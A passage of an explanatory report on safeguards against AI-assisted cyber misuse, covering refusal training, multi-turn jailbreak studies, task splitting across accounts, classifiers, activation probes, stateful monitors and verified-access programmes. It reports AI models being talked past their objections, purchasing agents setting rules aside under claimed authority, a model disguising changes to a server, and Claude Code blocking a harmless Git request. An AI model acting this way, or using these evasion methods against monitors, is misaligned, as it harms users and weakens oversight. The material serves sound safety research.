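−log σ(*b* × [log(*p*(*r* | *x*) / *p*₀(*r* | *x*)) − log(*p*(*h* | *x*) / *p*₀(*h* | *x*))])

Here *p*₀ is the model before this training, *b* is a constant, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The quantity falls as the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful reply less likely than in the original model.

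Both methods, like the reward OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, score replies to a fixed piece of text. The score cannot depend on whether the user is telling the truth, because the text does not show it. The scores also cover only the texts used in training, so a model can score almost perfectly on those and still respond wrongly in a conversation unlike any of them.

### Practice on single requests

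Much of the published research trains models on one request and one reply at a time. The training set in *TRACE* (2026) contains 400 harmful requests, each with a preferred safe reply and a rejected one, but no multi-turn conversations. *TRACE* also uses this set to train models with seven rival methods, and tests the resulting models on seven kinds of multi-turn attack. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) describes existing safety datasets for image-handling models as single-turn too, and adds 11,270 multi-turn dialogues.

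*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) found that image-and-text models trained on single requests seemed very safe when tested the same way, but lost more than 40% of their safety in multi-turn tests. They also became less helpful. Training on whole conversations improved results on both kinds of test. On a separate multi-turn test, it raised a small model's safety score from 42.3 to 67.0 and its helpfulness score from 18.5 to 43.9.

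To train on conversations, developers have to decide which replies to correct. *MUSE* (2025) takes conversations from an automated red-teaming search and corrects the replies that completed an attack, as well as replies at earlier turns that the search rated as risky. The model rewrites each unsafe reply as a safer one, then learns to prefer the rewrite in that context. Correcting earlier turns is useful because an objection at the end can come too late, as when a model objected after it had already written the Android TV operator's software.

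Commercial developers do not publish their full training sets, so outsiders cannot tell how many conversations those sets contain. However, OpenAI tests its models against attackers that adapt over several turns.

### A decision in the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that refusal training mainly changes the probabilities of a reply's first few tokens, which determine whether the reply opens as a refusal. It also found that a model without refusal training became about as safe as a trained one when made to open its replies with a refusal.

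*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) gives three reasons why refusal training mainly changes the start of a reply. People usually refuse at the start of an answer, so the training examples do too. Developers limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour, to keep it useful. Because each token depends on those before it, changing the opening is an efficient way to change the whole reply.

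To study how a model learns from a refusal, Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with one refusal and one harmful reply, and measured how well two Llama models predicted each token of the replies before any refusal training. In both kinds of reply, the models gave the tokens much higher probabilities after the opening. A model without refusal training can therefore finish a refusal once it has begun, so that training has little to correct in the later words.

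They also prove a limit on how much the model can learn from the later words. The gradient measures how strongly training can move the probability of the next token. If the model already gives that token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient is smaller than *C*√(2ε), where *C* is a constant. At a probability of 0.98, ε is 0.02 and the limit is 0.2*C*. At probabilities around 0.5, which the researchers regard as high for ordinary language, the limit is about *C* and restricts very little. The proof supports the general tendency but does not predict how strong it will be in a real model.

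The model also tends to continue a harmful reply once it has begun one. In an ordinary chat, the user cannot write the opening of the model's reply, but if a request looks harmless enough to get a helpful opening, the model may be unlikely to refuse after that.

Lyu and colleagues trained a model to break off harmful text at any point in a reply and refuse. The model got better at recovering from the kind of failure it was trained on. But the method did not solve the wider problem, because against several common jailbreaks the model was only competitive with models trained in other ways.

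Another method, called circuit breakers, changes the model's internal activity instead of its wording. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) explains that this training makes the model's internal representation of a harmful input unrelated to the one it had before, which blocks the harmful output. The protection doesn't depend on the opening words, but developers still have to supply examples of harmful inputs, and these are unlikely to include a routine programming task that is part of a break-in.

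### Consistency with earlier turns

In a conversation, a model's input includes its own earlier replies. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) tested how strongly models stick to a position on moral questions. Models committed to the same content far more often when the researchers presented it as the model's own past judgement. A model that had committed to a position would defend it a round later, even if it had originally preferred another. Attributing the position to the model had a large effect on older models, a much weaker effect on newer ones, and hardly any on GPT-5.4.

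An earlier refusal can also carry over to later turns. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) cites multilingual red-teaming in which attack success fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when a conversation began with a refusal. The refusal may not have caused the whole drop, since the requests that models refuse at the start may be the most obviously harmful ones.

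Jordan therefore tested the effect on nine commercial models. Each model received 60 requests for a critical opinion about a type of real institution. Sometimes the request came first, sometimes after a harmless question that the model had answered, and sometimes after a more extreme version written to be refused. The table shows how often four of the models complied.

| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After a more extreme request |
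|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

Making the extreme request first made Opus 5 much more willing to answer the milder one, but made the other three models less willing. Jordan interprets both results as the models staying consistent with their earlier replies. On this reading, a model that has refused only the extreme version can still answer the milder one, while a model that has rejected the whole subject is more likely to refuse again.

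Asking for opinions about institutions is very different from asking for help with a computer intrusion. Jordan also tested requests from public benchmarks that the models had sometimes refused, most of which asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. On these requests, an earlier refusal did not significantly increase any model's compliance, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 percentage points. Consistency does affect refusal, but whether it makes refusal more or less likely depends on the model and the request.

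### Claims that look the same from everyone

The value of a claim of permission as evidence depends on how many honest people make it. In an invented example, a model receives security requests from 100,000 users, 100 of whom are malicious. All 100 claim to have permission, and so do 59,940 (60%) of the 99,900 honest users.

The chance that a request is malicious is 0.1% before the model reads the user's claim of permission and 100 ÷ (100 + 59,940), or about 0.17%, afterward. The claim raises the chance slightly, but a request that includes it is still almost certainly honest.

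Refusing everyone who claimed permission would stop all 100 malicious users, but it would also turn away 59,940 honest ones, about 600 for each malicious user. It would not work for long, because malicious users could leave out the claim. A user who claimed permission would be as likely to be malicious as honest only if just 100 of the 99,900 honest users made the claim.

A sign that honest users rarely give would be much more useful. Suppose half of malicious users and one in 1,000 honest users asked the chatbot to destroy a live system's logs. About a third of those who asked would be malicious, roughly 200 times the share among those who claimed permission. These numbers are invented too, and nobody has published the real ones.

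In the student defence competition, models refused more often when a request included a claim of permission. Among requests that contained attackers' vocabulary, Campbell and colleagues found a refusal rate of 50.0% with such a claim and 28.7% without. Their averages imply that only about ten requests had both, so the 50% figure is rough. They add that an automated defensive agent's standing instructions would probably say it is authorised, and that the agent, unlike a person, might be unable to rephrase a refused request.

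Models can also give too much weight to a claim of authority. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The standing instructions included an environmental regulation favouring certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. Across the experiments, the models chose a certified supplier between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time.

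A manager's blanket permission to ignore the rule caused large failures, as did pressure from employees who cited deadlines, budgets or their own authority. Company policies in the standing instructions that told the model to follow the rule reduced these failures but did not eliminate them. Employees could also persuade an assistant that had broken the rule to follow it. Buying toner is much less dangerous than attacking a network, but here too the models acted on claims of authority they could not check.

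### Harm that appears only when the parts are joined

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) explains why judging replies one at a time cannot prevent task splitting. It describes a forbidden text as a set of permitted parts and a structure that joins them. A user can request the parts in separate conversations and combine them elsewhere, so the forbidden text never passes through the model or a filter that checks its replies.

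A model could avoid this by refusing the parts too, but many of them are ordinary software that honest programmers need. The problem would therefore remain even if refusal training worked perfectly on every individual reply.

The argument assumes that the user knows *S* and which parts to request, which Glukhov and colleagues note can be a strong assumption. For example, a user who builds a forbidden text out of single letters must already know the whole text, so the model contributes nothing. The danger is greatest when the parts are hard to make and easy to join. Glukhov and colleagues also suggest that the user might learn the structure from the model, and that software connected to the model might join the parts. The framework in the 2025 espionage campaign did much of that work for its operators.

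A second result, Rice's theorem from computer science, implies that no method can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour falls into a permitted class. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised machines with unlimited memory, but they note that virus scanning has long involved a practical version of the same problem.

They conclude that developers should treat misuse as a security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring, because better training cannot be guaranteed to prevent it. They did not analyse methods that read a model's internal activity. They also did not analyse systems that judge a user's inputs and the model's outputs together, but they expect these systems to remain vulnerable to splitting.

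### More turns or more tries

A refusal rate measured on single attempts can also overstate a model's safety against someone who keeps trying. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time and a user makes 20 independent tries. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%.

Real tries are not independent, partly because some requests are much easier to get past a model than others. If 5% of requests always succeeded and the rest never did, the average refusal rate would still be 95%, but 20 tries at the same request would succeed no more often than one.

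*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models the more realistic cases in between, where the chance of success varies from request to request. It uses a beta distribution, a standard curve for unknown probabilities. With an average chance of 5% and a plausible amount of variation (parameters 0.5 and 9.5), 20 tries would succeed for about 44% of requests rather than 64%.

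Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate over 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one automated attack did worse than another on the first try but better by the fifteenth, so a developer who tested only single tries would have ranked them in the wrong order.

Other factors can raise or lower the odds. Attempts within one conversation affect each other because earlier refusals stay in the text, and the user may learn from each reply how to word the next request. The developer may also notice the attempts and close the account.

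One success also does not mean that the method will work again. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting a jailbreak as successful only if it works on all *k* attempts, which is a much harder test. This test suits an intruder who needs the model's help at many steps, but someone who needs a single answer has to succeed only once.

Long conversations may be dangerous in themselves, or they may mainly give the user more tries. To separate these effects, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared a single direct request, repeated requests with small changes of wording, and a conversation of similar length that led up to the request gradually. The figures are the share of attacks that succeeded.

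| Model | One direct request | Repeated requests | Gradual conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repetition added only two to six percentage points. If tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, one retry would have raised Llama-3's success rate from 34% to 56%. The gradual conversation did far better than repetition, so on these older models the content of the earlier turns mattered much more than their number.

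*MultiBreak* (2026) also found that conversations exposed more failures than single prompts with the same harmful aims. But its single prompts came from a separate automated tool, so part of the difference may be due to how well each set of attacks was written.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that published success rates partly reflect how much searching the attacker is allowed to do. It tested five automated multi-turn attacks, first with up to 50 exchanges and each attack's original rules for retries and restarts, then with at most 10 exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts. Against GPT-5, one attack's success rate fell from 81.1% to 45.9%, while another's stayed at about 24%.

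The definition of success made a large difference too. When Zhang and colleagues required three automated judges to agree, the attack that had scored 81.1% under its original conditions scored 20.8%. With both the limited budget and the stricter judging, the five attacks succeeded against GPT-5 between 7.6% and 25.2% of the time. More tries and lenient judges therefore explain much, but not all, of the high success rates in earlier papers.

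*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) found that multi-turn testing succeeded more often than single-turn testing for some tasks and models but not others. However, later turns always revealed some failures that the first turn had missed.

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested how much of a successful attack's conversation was needed to reproduce its result. They removed the earliest user messages, ran the rest in a new conversation and let the model write new replies. On average, about the later half of the messages was enough to get as far as before. For successful two-turn attacks, the averages imply that the last message alone was enough in 54% of cases with one attack method and 64% with another.

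Many early turns therefore did little to change the model's later behaviour. Wei and colleagues caution that attackers may still have needed those turns to work out what to ask next.

Most of these results are compatible. Extra turns help an attacker when they change how the model reads the final request, or when the replies show the attacker what to try next. A longer conversation does not by itself weaken a model, and in Jordan's experiment a harmless first question made all nine models less willing to comply. Safety testers should therefore report how many exchanges and restarts they allowed, because a success rate means little without those numbers.

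### Behaviour that training makes rare but not impossible

Retries and long conversations can both succeed because training usually makes a harmful reply less likely without ruling it out. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, a suitable prompt can bring out any behaviour that still has some probability of occurring.

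They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved (*P*₋) and one well behaved (*P*₊):

*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊

Before anyone writes a prompt, the badly behaved source has a small weight, α. A prompt changes the weights, because it is evidence about which source is producing the text. The number β is a minimum for how strongly, on average, each sentence from the bad source distinguishes it from the good one. The theorem guarantees that some prompt will bring the model's behaviour within a small margin ε of the bad source's level. The length it needs, in sentences, is:

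(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The weight α appears only inside a logarithm, so making bad behaviour much rarer lengthens the required prompt very little. If training made α a thousand times smaller, the prompt would need another 6.9/β sentences, or about 0.35 to 1.4 sentences using the researchers' estimates of 5 to 20 for β.

The theorem's assumptions limit how far it applies to real products. The model must divide into two sources that stay distinguishable, and the bad one must behave badly whatever the prompt. The theorem shows that a suitable prompt exists, not that an ordinary user could find it. It doesn't cover filters, account bans, or whether the resulting text would be correct or useful to an intruder. In their experiments, Wolf and colleagues used Llama 2 models and traits such as agreeableness, with separately trained models standing in for the two sources.

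A further theorem shows that the guarantee requires more text from the user in a conversation than in a single prompt. Early in a conversation, a well-trained model will probably reply well. Its replies then become evidence for the good source, and the user has to outweigh that evidence. In one case the researchers measured, the main term came to about 1.5 extra sentences from the user for each sentence the model had written. This fits the models in Jordan's experiment that became less willing after a refusal, but not Opus 5.

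### Reasoning before answering

If a model's decision to refuse depends too much on the opening words of its reply, the model could assess the request before it begins to answer. OpenAI already uses examples in which a model reasons through the written policy. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment and then an explicit decision, and that decision controls the rest of the reply.

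The researchers compared this model's token probabilities with those of a version without the safety training. The differences spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. The training had therefore moved the choice from the first few words to a stage where the model considers the request. This change removes one weak point, but it does not by itself show that the model decides correctly more often.

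GPT-5's results offer some indirect support. Under Zhang and colleagues' strictest conditions, the five attacks succeeded 17.6% to 67.3% of the time against the older GPT-4o and 7.6% to 25.2% of the time against GPT-5. But the two models differ in many ways, and Zhang and colleagues note that safeguards outside the model may partly explain the results for commercial models.

A model can consider a rule and still break it. Okamoto and colleagues examined more than 6,000 cases in which a purchasing assistant broke the regulation. In 96% of them, the assistant's stated reasoning mentioned the regulation and then gave a reason to set it aside. The experiment did not test models trained specifically to reason about safety policies, which might do better. The bulk-email project that Talos recovered shows a similar pattern: the model explained its objection and later argued itself out of it.

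Better reasoning could help a model detect claims that conflict with the rest of the conversation, but it cannot establish whether a consistent story is true or reveal what the same user has requested in another session.

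## Safeguards outside the model: classifiers, monitoring and verified users

Developers also put safeguards around their models to use information that refusal training cannot. Software can check a reply as the model writes it, compare requests from different sessions or ask the user for a passport. All of these checks sometimes stop honest users, many of whom are defending systems against intrusions.

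### Classifiers on prompts and replies

A classifier reads much the same text as the model, so it has no more information about the user. But it only has to classify that text, not write a useful answer, and its developer can retrain it without changing the chatbot.

Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that got past both because neither the prompt nor the reply looked harmful by itself. Disguising the text also lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a hard science test, from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and 49% with another. The gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find a method that reduces accuracy less.

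Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the reply together. It scores the prompt first, then rescores the conversation every few words as the model writes, and can stop a reply partway through. It costs about 50% more to run than the older pair of classifiers. To save money, Anthropic added a cheaper first stage that reads every exchange and passes only suspicious ones, about a tenth of the traffic, to the exchange classifier. The first stage can be oversensitive because the exchanges it flags are checked again rather than refused. In the final version, the first stage is a probe.

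Red-teamers attacked each version. In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Share of real queries refused | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
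| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The evidence that the final system costs less to run is stronger than the evidence that it is more robust. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious jailbreaks, and a system that was no more robust would still have one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The evidence of improvement is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had eight serious jailbreaks where the old rate predicts about 19, although Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards between rounds.

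Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts working outside the bounty programme found some universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without a probe, using automated tools and considerable effort.

All of these tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A refusal rate as low as one query in 2,000 would be much harder to achieve for computer security, where many more of the detailed questions have legitimate purposes.

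Anthropic's Fable 5 has classifiers for cyber requests, and when they block one, an older model answers instead. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct blocks and covers every kind of fallback, so it is an upper limit on how often honest users are disrupted and does not give the false-alarm rate. It also cannot be compared with the 0.05% figure, because one session may contain many queries.

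An exchange classifier reads the model's output, so it could have caught Claude when it disguised its changes to the Mexican civil registry's server without the attacker asking it to in that session. It would probably have allowed GTG-1002's isolated tasks, such as checking whether a credential worked.

### Probes on internal activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds them up and converts the total into a probability:

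*p*(harmful) = σ(*W* · ψ + *b*)

Here ψ stands for the activations, *W* for the weights and *b* for a constant, and σ again turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

A probe that runs while the model is still writing needs careful training, because the training labels describe whole exchanges and a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. If the probe were penalised for scoring such a beginning as harmless, it would learn to give uncertain scores to innocent text that starts the same way. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give the most weight in training to the points where the probe's harm score is highest. They also average its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word cannot trigger a block.

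A probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. For one open model, the researchers estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. On a set of about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the best probe missed about 1.4%, nearly matching a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5.

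The probe and the classifier also made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe supplies 55% of the score for a suspicious exchange and the classifier supplies 45%. During a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage.

Used alone, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. It also relies on the model's representation of the conversation, so if a model has accepted a false story and represents the work as harmless, the probe may make the same mistake. A probe could help detect disguised wording, but it cannot check whether a plainly worded claim of permission is true.

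### Following a conversation

Early guard models judged each query and reply separately. Newer ones follow the dialogue, and some add up the risk over successive turns (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *D-Judge*). Such a monitor would suit the Android TV case, but it can act only once the intent is evident, and by then the model in that case had already delivered working code.

*D-Judge* tries to interfere earlier, by rewriting the model's replies. Many automated multi-turn attacks use a second model, a judge, to score how close each reply comes to the harmful goal. The attacking program uses the score to decide what to send next. Because these scores depend on style as well as substance, D-Judge rewords each reply to look more harmful than it is while keeping its meaning. The attacking program then bases its next messages on inflated scores. If an early reply gets the highest score, the attack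 may stop before it obtains anything useful.

To train the rewriter, Gong and colleagues collected pairs of replies with the same meaning but different harmfulness scores. A separate check rejects any rewrite that changes the meaning. The method reduced the success of five multi-turn and two single-turn attacks on GPT-4o, and even rewriting only the first reply in a conversation helped. Performance on harmless tasks fell slightly.

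Rewriting protects against a program that relies on another model's assessment. A person can ignore how alarming the replies look, and an intruder who asks for code can run it to see whether it works. The Mexican attacker and most of the people in Cisco Talos's logs worked this way, so rewriting would have done little to slow them.

### Comparing sessions and accounts

Task splitting hides a job from any monitor that looks at one conversation at a time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) states the difference formally. A series of messages contains direct harm if at least one message *c* achieves a harmful aim *h* by itself:

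∃*i* ≤ *t*, ∃*h* ∈ *H* : *c*ᵢ ⊨ *h*

In words, at least one of the *t* messages so far is enough for some aim in the set *H*. A split job may contain no such message. The monitor's designer also cannot list everything in *H*, because nobody knows every harmful aim in advance.

*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes how an attacker might use a strong, safeguarded model for the difficult parts of a task and a weak model on their own computer to combine the answers. In one example, a person seeks a remote job under a false identity. The strong model's provider could recognise that scheme only by looking at many requests together.

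A stateful monitor, which keeps a record across sessions, can do this. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tested one on simulated traffic that contained cyber attacks spread over many conversations. The same small OpenAI model made all the judgements, so the main difference was whether the monitor could connect the conversations.

With ten harmless conversations for each attack conversation, a standard monitor caught 75.0% of the attack campaigns and wrongly flagged 2.72% of the harmless conversations. Depending on its settings, the stateful monitor caught 81.1% to 87.2% of the campaigns and wrongly flagged 2.35% to 3.09% of the harmless conversations.

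The stateful monitor's advantage grew when harmless traffic was a hundred times as common as attacks. It then caught 85.0% of campaigns with a false-alarm rate of 4.30%, while the standard monitor would have had a false-alarm rate of 9.01% if set to catch as many. The stateful monitor also caught attacks sooner, after 25.4 harmful steps on the study's measure of delay, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. Most traffic took only slightly longer to process than under ordinary monitoring.

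Even the better false-alarm rate, 4.30%, is too high for automatic bans, because it would mean 43,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations. A company could use the alerts to decide which conversations to examine more closely, but a more accurate reviewer, human or automated, would have to make the final decision.

A monitor can sometimes detect a cyber attack that has been split into smaller requests, because often at least one of them is harmful in itself. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out that an agent carrying out such an attack typically does something harmful, such as collecting credentials, several requests before it completes the job. A monitor that catches this step does not have to work out the final aim.

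Deciding which accounts belong together remains a problem. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) argues that stateful monitoring has done well in tests where the monitor could see all the conversations across which the attacker shared answers. To test what happens when it cannot, the researchers used a monitor that groups similar conversations from different accounts. They kept the visible text the same and changed only who was behind it. In one version a single group pooled the answers, and in the other several unconnected people happened to ask related questions.

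The two versions have the same text, so a monitor that reads only the text cannot flag one without flagging the other. GTG-1002 also spread its work over many accounts, though Anthropic eventually connected them.

### Verifying the user

Verified access lets developers check claims outside the chat that users cannot prove within it. Security professionals show the developer once who they are and what work they do, and the developer then relaxes some safeguards on their accounts. The developer can set stricter safeguards for everyone else, because a tester whose work gets blocked can apply for verified access.

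OpenAI launched its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in early 2026. At the start, OpenAI combined refusal training with automated monitors, warned that both might hamper legitimate security work and offered an invitation-only route for teams that needed more. In April it added levels with stricter identity checks for greater capability, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). With GPT-5.5, OpenAI described three levels:

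- The default model keeps its standard safeguards and serves general users and developers.
- Trusted Access gives verified defenders more precise safeguards for work such as code review, analysing malicious software and checking that a repair works.
- GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive, also allows authorised red-teaming and penetration tests, with stronger verification and more controls on the account.

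Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had a single level until 6 October 2026, when the company divided it into three tiers. Anthropic sets them out as follows:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming that reported flaws are real | No default limit |
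| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests, building attack tools and exploits | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 |

Higher tiers require more evidence. A company's own red team has to name its leader, show that the company runs a serious security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems and independent bug bounty work, so a firm that tests its clients' systems needs separate approval for each service it sells.

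Some uses remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious aim. The Android TV operator's software would therefore be forbidden even to an approved team.

Verification still does not prove that a target's owner has agreed to a test. An approved tester could exceed a contract or lie about having one. But Anthropic would know which organisation had made the claim and could withdraw its access, whereas the GTG-1002 operators had nothing to lose by inventing an employer.

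### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic went further and kept a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it judged the model too good at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a scheme to let selected organisations use the model to secure important software, and Axios put their number at about 40. At the time, OpenAI was trying to make its tools more widely available to defenders.

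Anthropic then widened access in steps. In June, it released Fable 5 to the public with cyber safeguards. In August, it put Mythos 5 into its own security product, promised it for partners' products and announced a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). In October, the Glasswing members moved to the Specialized Access tier, and newer Mythos models became available in all three tiers.

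An individual researcher with a paid account can now use a Mythos model after an identity check, though with more safeguards than on the higher tiers. The strictest restrictions on this class of model therefore lasted about six months. They gave the selected organisations time to repair flaws before others could use similar models to find them, but did not settle who should have such models permanently.

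### The cost to defenders

Stricter safeguards for the general public have interrupted ordinary work. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code in April to look for interesting patterns in new configuration options for Git, a tool programmers use to track changes to their code. Claude Code blocked the request as a violation of the usage policy and referred him to the verification programme.

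People can still use Anthropic's general models to review code, fix known flaws and look for weaknesses in their own source code, but Anthropic warns that classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or tests of whether an exploit works. The classifiers may block permitted work even for approved users while the company adjusts the system.

The argument over Fable 5's suspension in June showed how hard that adjustment is. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a critic of the government's decision who said the prompts in the reported jailbreak "worked because they were defensive requests". In the critic's view, the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders is find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and a developer cannot remove that ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

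Later events partly support the critic. The filter that Anthropic added blocks over 99% of attempts to use the reported technique, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026), but it also causes more false alarms in routine coding. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8. This reduces the harm to honest users, who get a weaker model's answer instead of none, but it helps less when their work needs the stronger model.

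### Exclusion, privacy and stolen accounts

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raises the broader objection that two companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools. Independent researchers have the most reason to worry, because Anthropic's programme gives individuals only Defense Access, however well qualified they are. A small testing firm without recognised credentials needs at least two certified testers and a year's registration to qualify for Red Team Access, so a penetration tester working alone cannot get it.

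Anthropic may also turn down an organisation because of the legal environment where it operates, or because it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The company worries that such customers could pass the capabilities on, or that a government could compel access to them.

Both companies reply that they want to reach defenders of every size. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, OpenAI's principles include using objective criteria, such as identity checks, so that its own preferences do not decide who gets access. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and lets rejected applicants reapply after seven. These policies address the complaint about delay better than the complaint about power, because the companies still write the criteria and Anthropic can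 withdraw access at its sole discretion.

Verification also requires people to give up some privacy. Individuals may have to show an identity document and take a live photograph of themselves. Participants must normally let Anthropic keep records of their use, and people may review conversations that the automated checks flag. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic keeps business customers' data from Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, for 30 days, and that the company says it uses the data against malicious activity and not for training. A penetration tester's records can describe a client's unfixed security flaws, so a leak could do serious damage.

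The monitors described above would need to keep some record of sessions to connect them. Anthropic lets certain organisations use the programme for internal work with no data retained, and plans to let eligible ones store the data on systems they control. Retaining no data protects privacy, but if an organisation with this arrangement misused its access, or an intruder took over its account, Anthropic would have less data to examine in an investigation.

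The most direct way around verification is to steal a verified user's credentials. Anthropic therefore requires a second proof of identity at login and limits API keys in Defense Access to seven days. In one of its September cases, an attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require phishing-resistant login methods and stop accepting API keys, so software will have to use short-lived credentials.

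The higher tiers already require background checks, devices that the organisation controls, and keys to be switched off in Anthropic's developer console. These measures make a stolen login less useful, but they would do little against an approved employee who misuses the account or an intruder who already controls an approved employee's computer.

### Handling reported jailbreaks

Outsiders find some failures that a developer's own tests miss, so safeguards also depend on how the developer handles their reports. In July 2026, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Its proposed severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, is meant to distinguish jailbreaks that unlock something minor from those that make a model much more dangerous.

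Such a scale would help with disputes like the one in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Shortly after Fable 5's release, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. A shared scale would let both sides argue about what the prompt had got the model to do.

iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (December 2026), citing IEEE Spectrum, reported a researcher's complaint that a jailbreak still worked after Anthropic had marked it as resolved, and that the company had not answered reports about it.

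### No malicious activity found on Fable or Mythos

In its September 2026 misuse report, which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. Among the kinds of misuse it examined, the only case it found on those models was one of illicit distillation, which means training one model on another's output to copy its abilities.

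This is some evidence that the safeguards work. During the same months, intruders were using Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and they would presumably have preferred a stronger model if they could have gotten useful help from it.

But the public had limited access to the models during the period. Mythos Preview went to selected organisations, which probably included few criminals. Fable 5 became public on 9 June, was soon suspended and returned on 1 July, so the public had it for little more than two months.

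Anthropic can also report only what it detects. If its monitoring caught 85% of campaigns, as the stateful monitor did in simulation, and detections were independent, the chance of missing three out of three campaigns would be 0.15³, or about 0.3%. Finding none would then be strong evidence that there were very few.

Real failures are unlikely to be independent. A method that hides one campaign will probably hide the next, and an operation split across unconnected accounts could escape a monitor every time. Anthropic's monitoring may also have missed the Mexican campaign until Gambit reported it.

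When Fable 5 blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it. Anthropic also does not say whether an operation that began on Fable and continued on Opus would count as misuse of Opus. The company chose its cases because they were notable or new, so they are not a full count of what it found on any model.

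## Bans, stolen keys and switching models: what happens after a refusal

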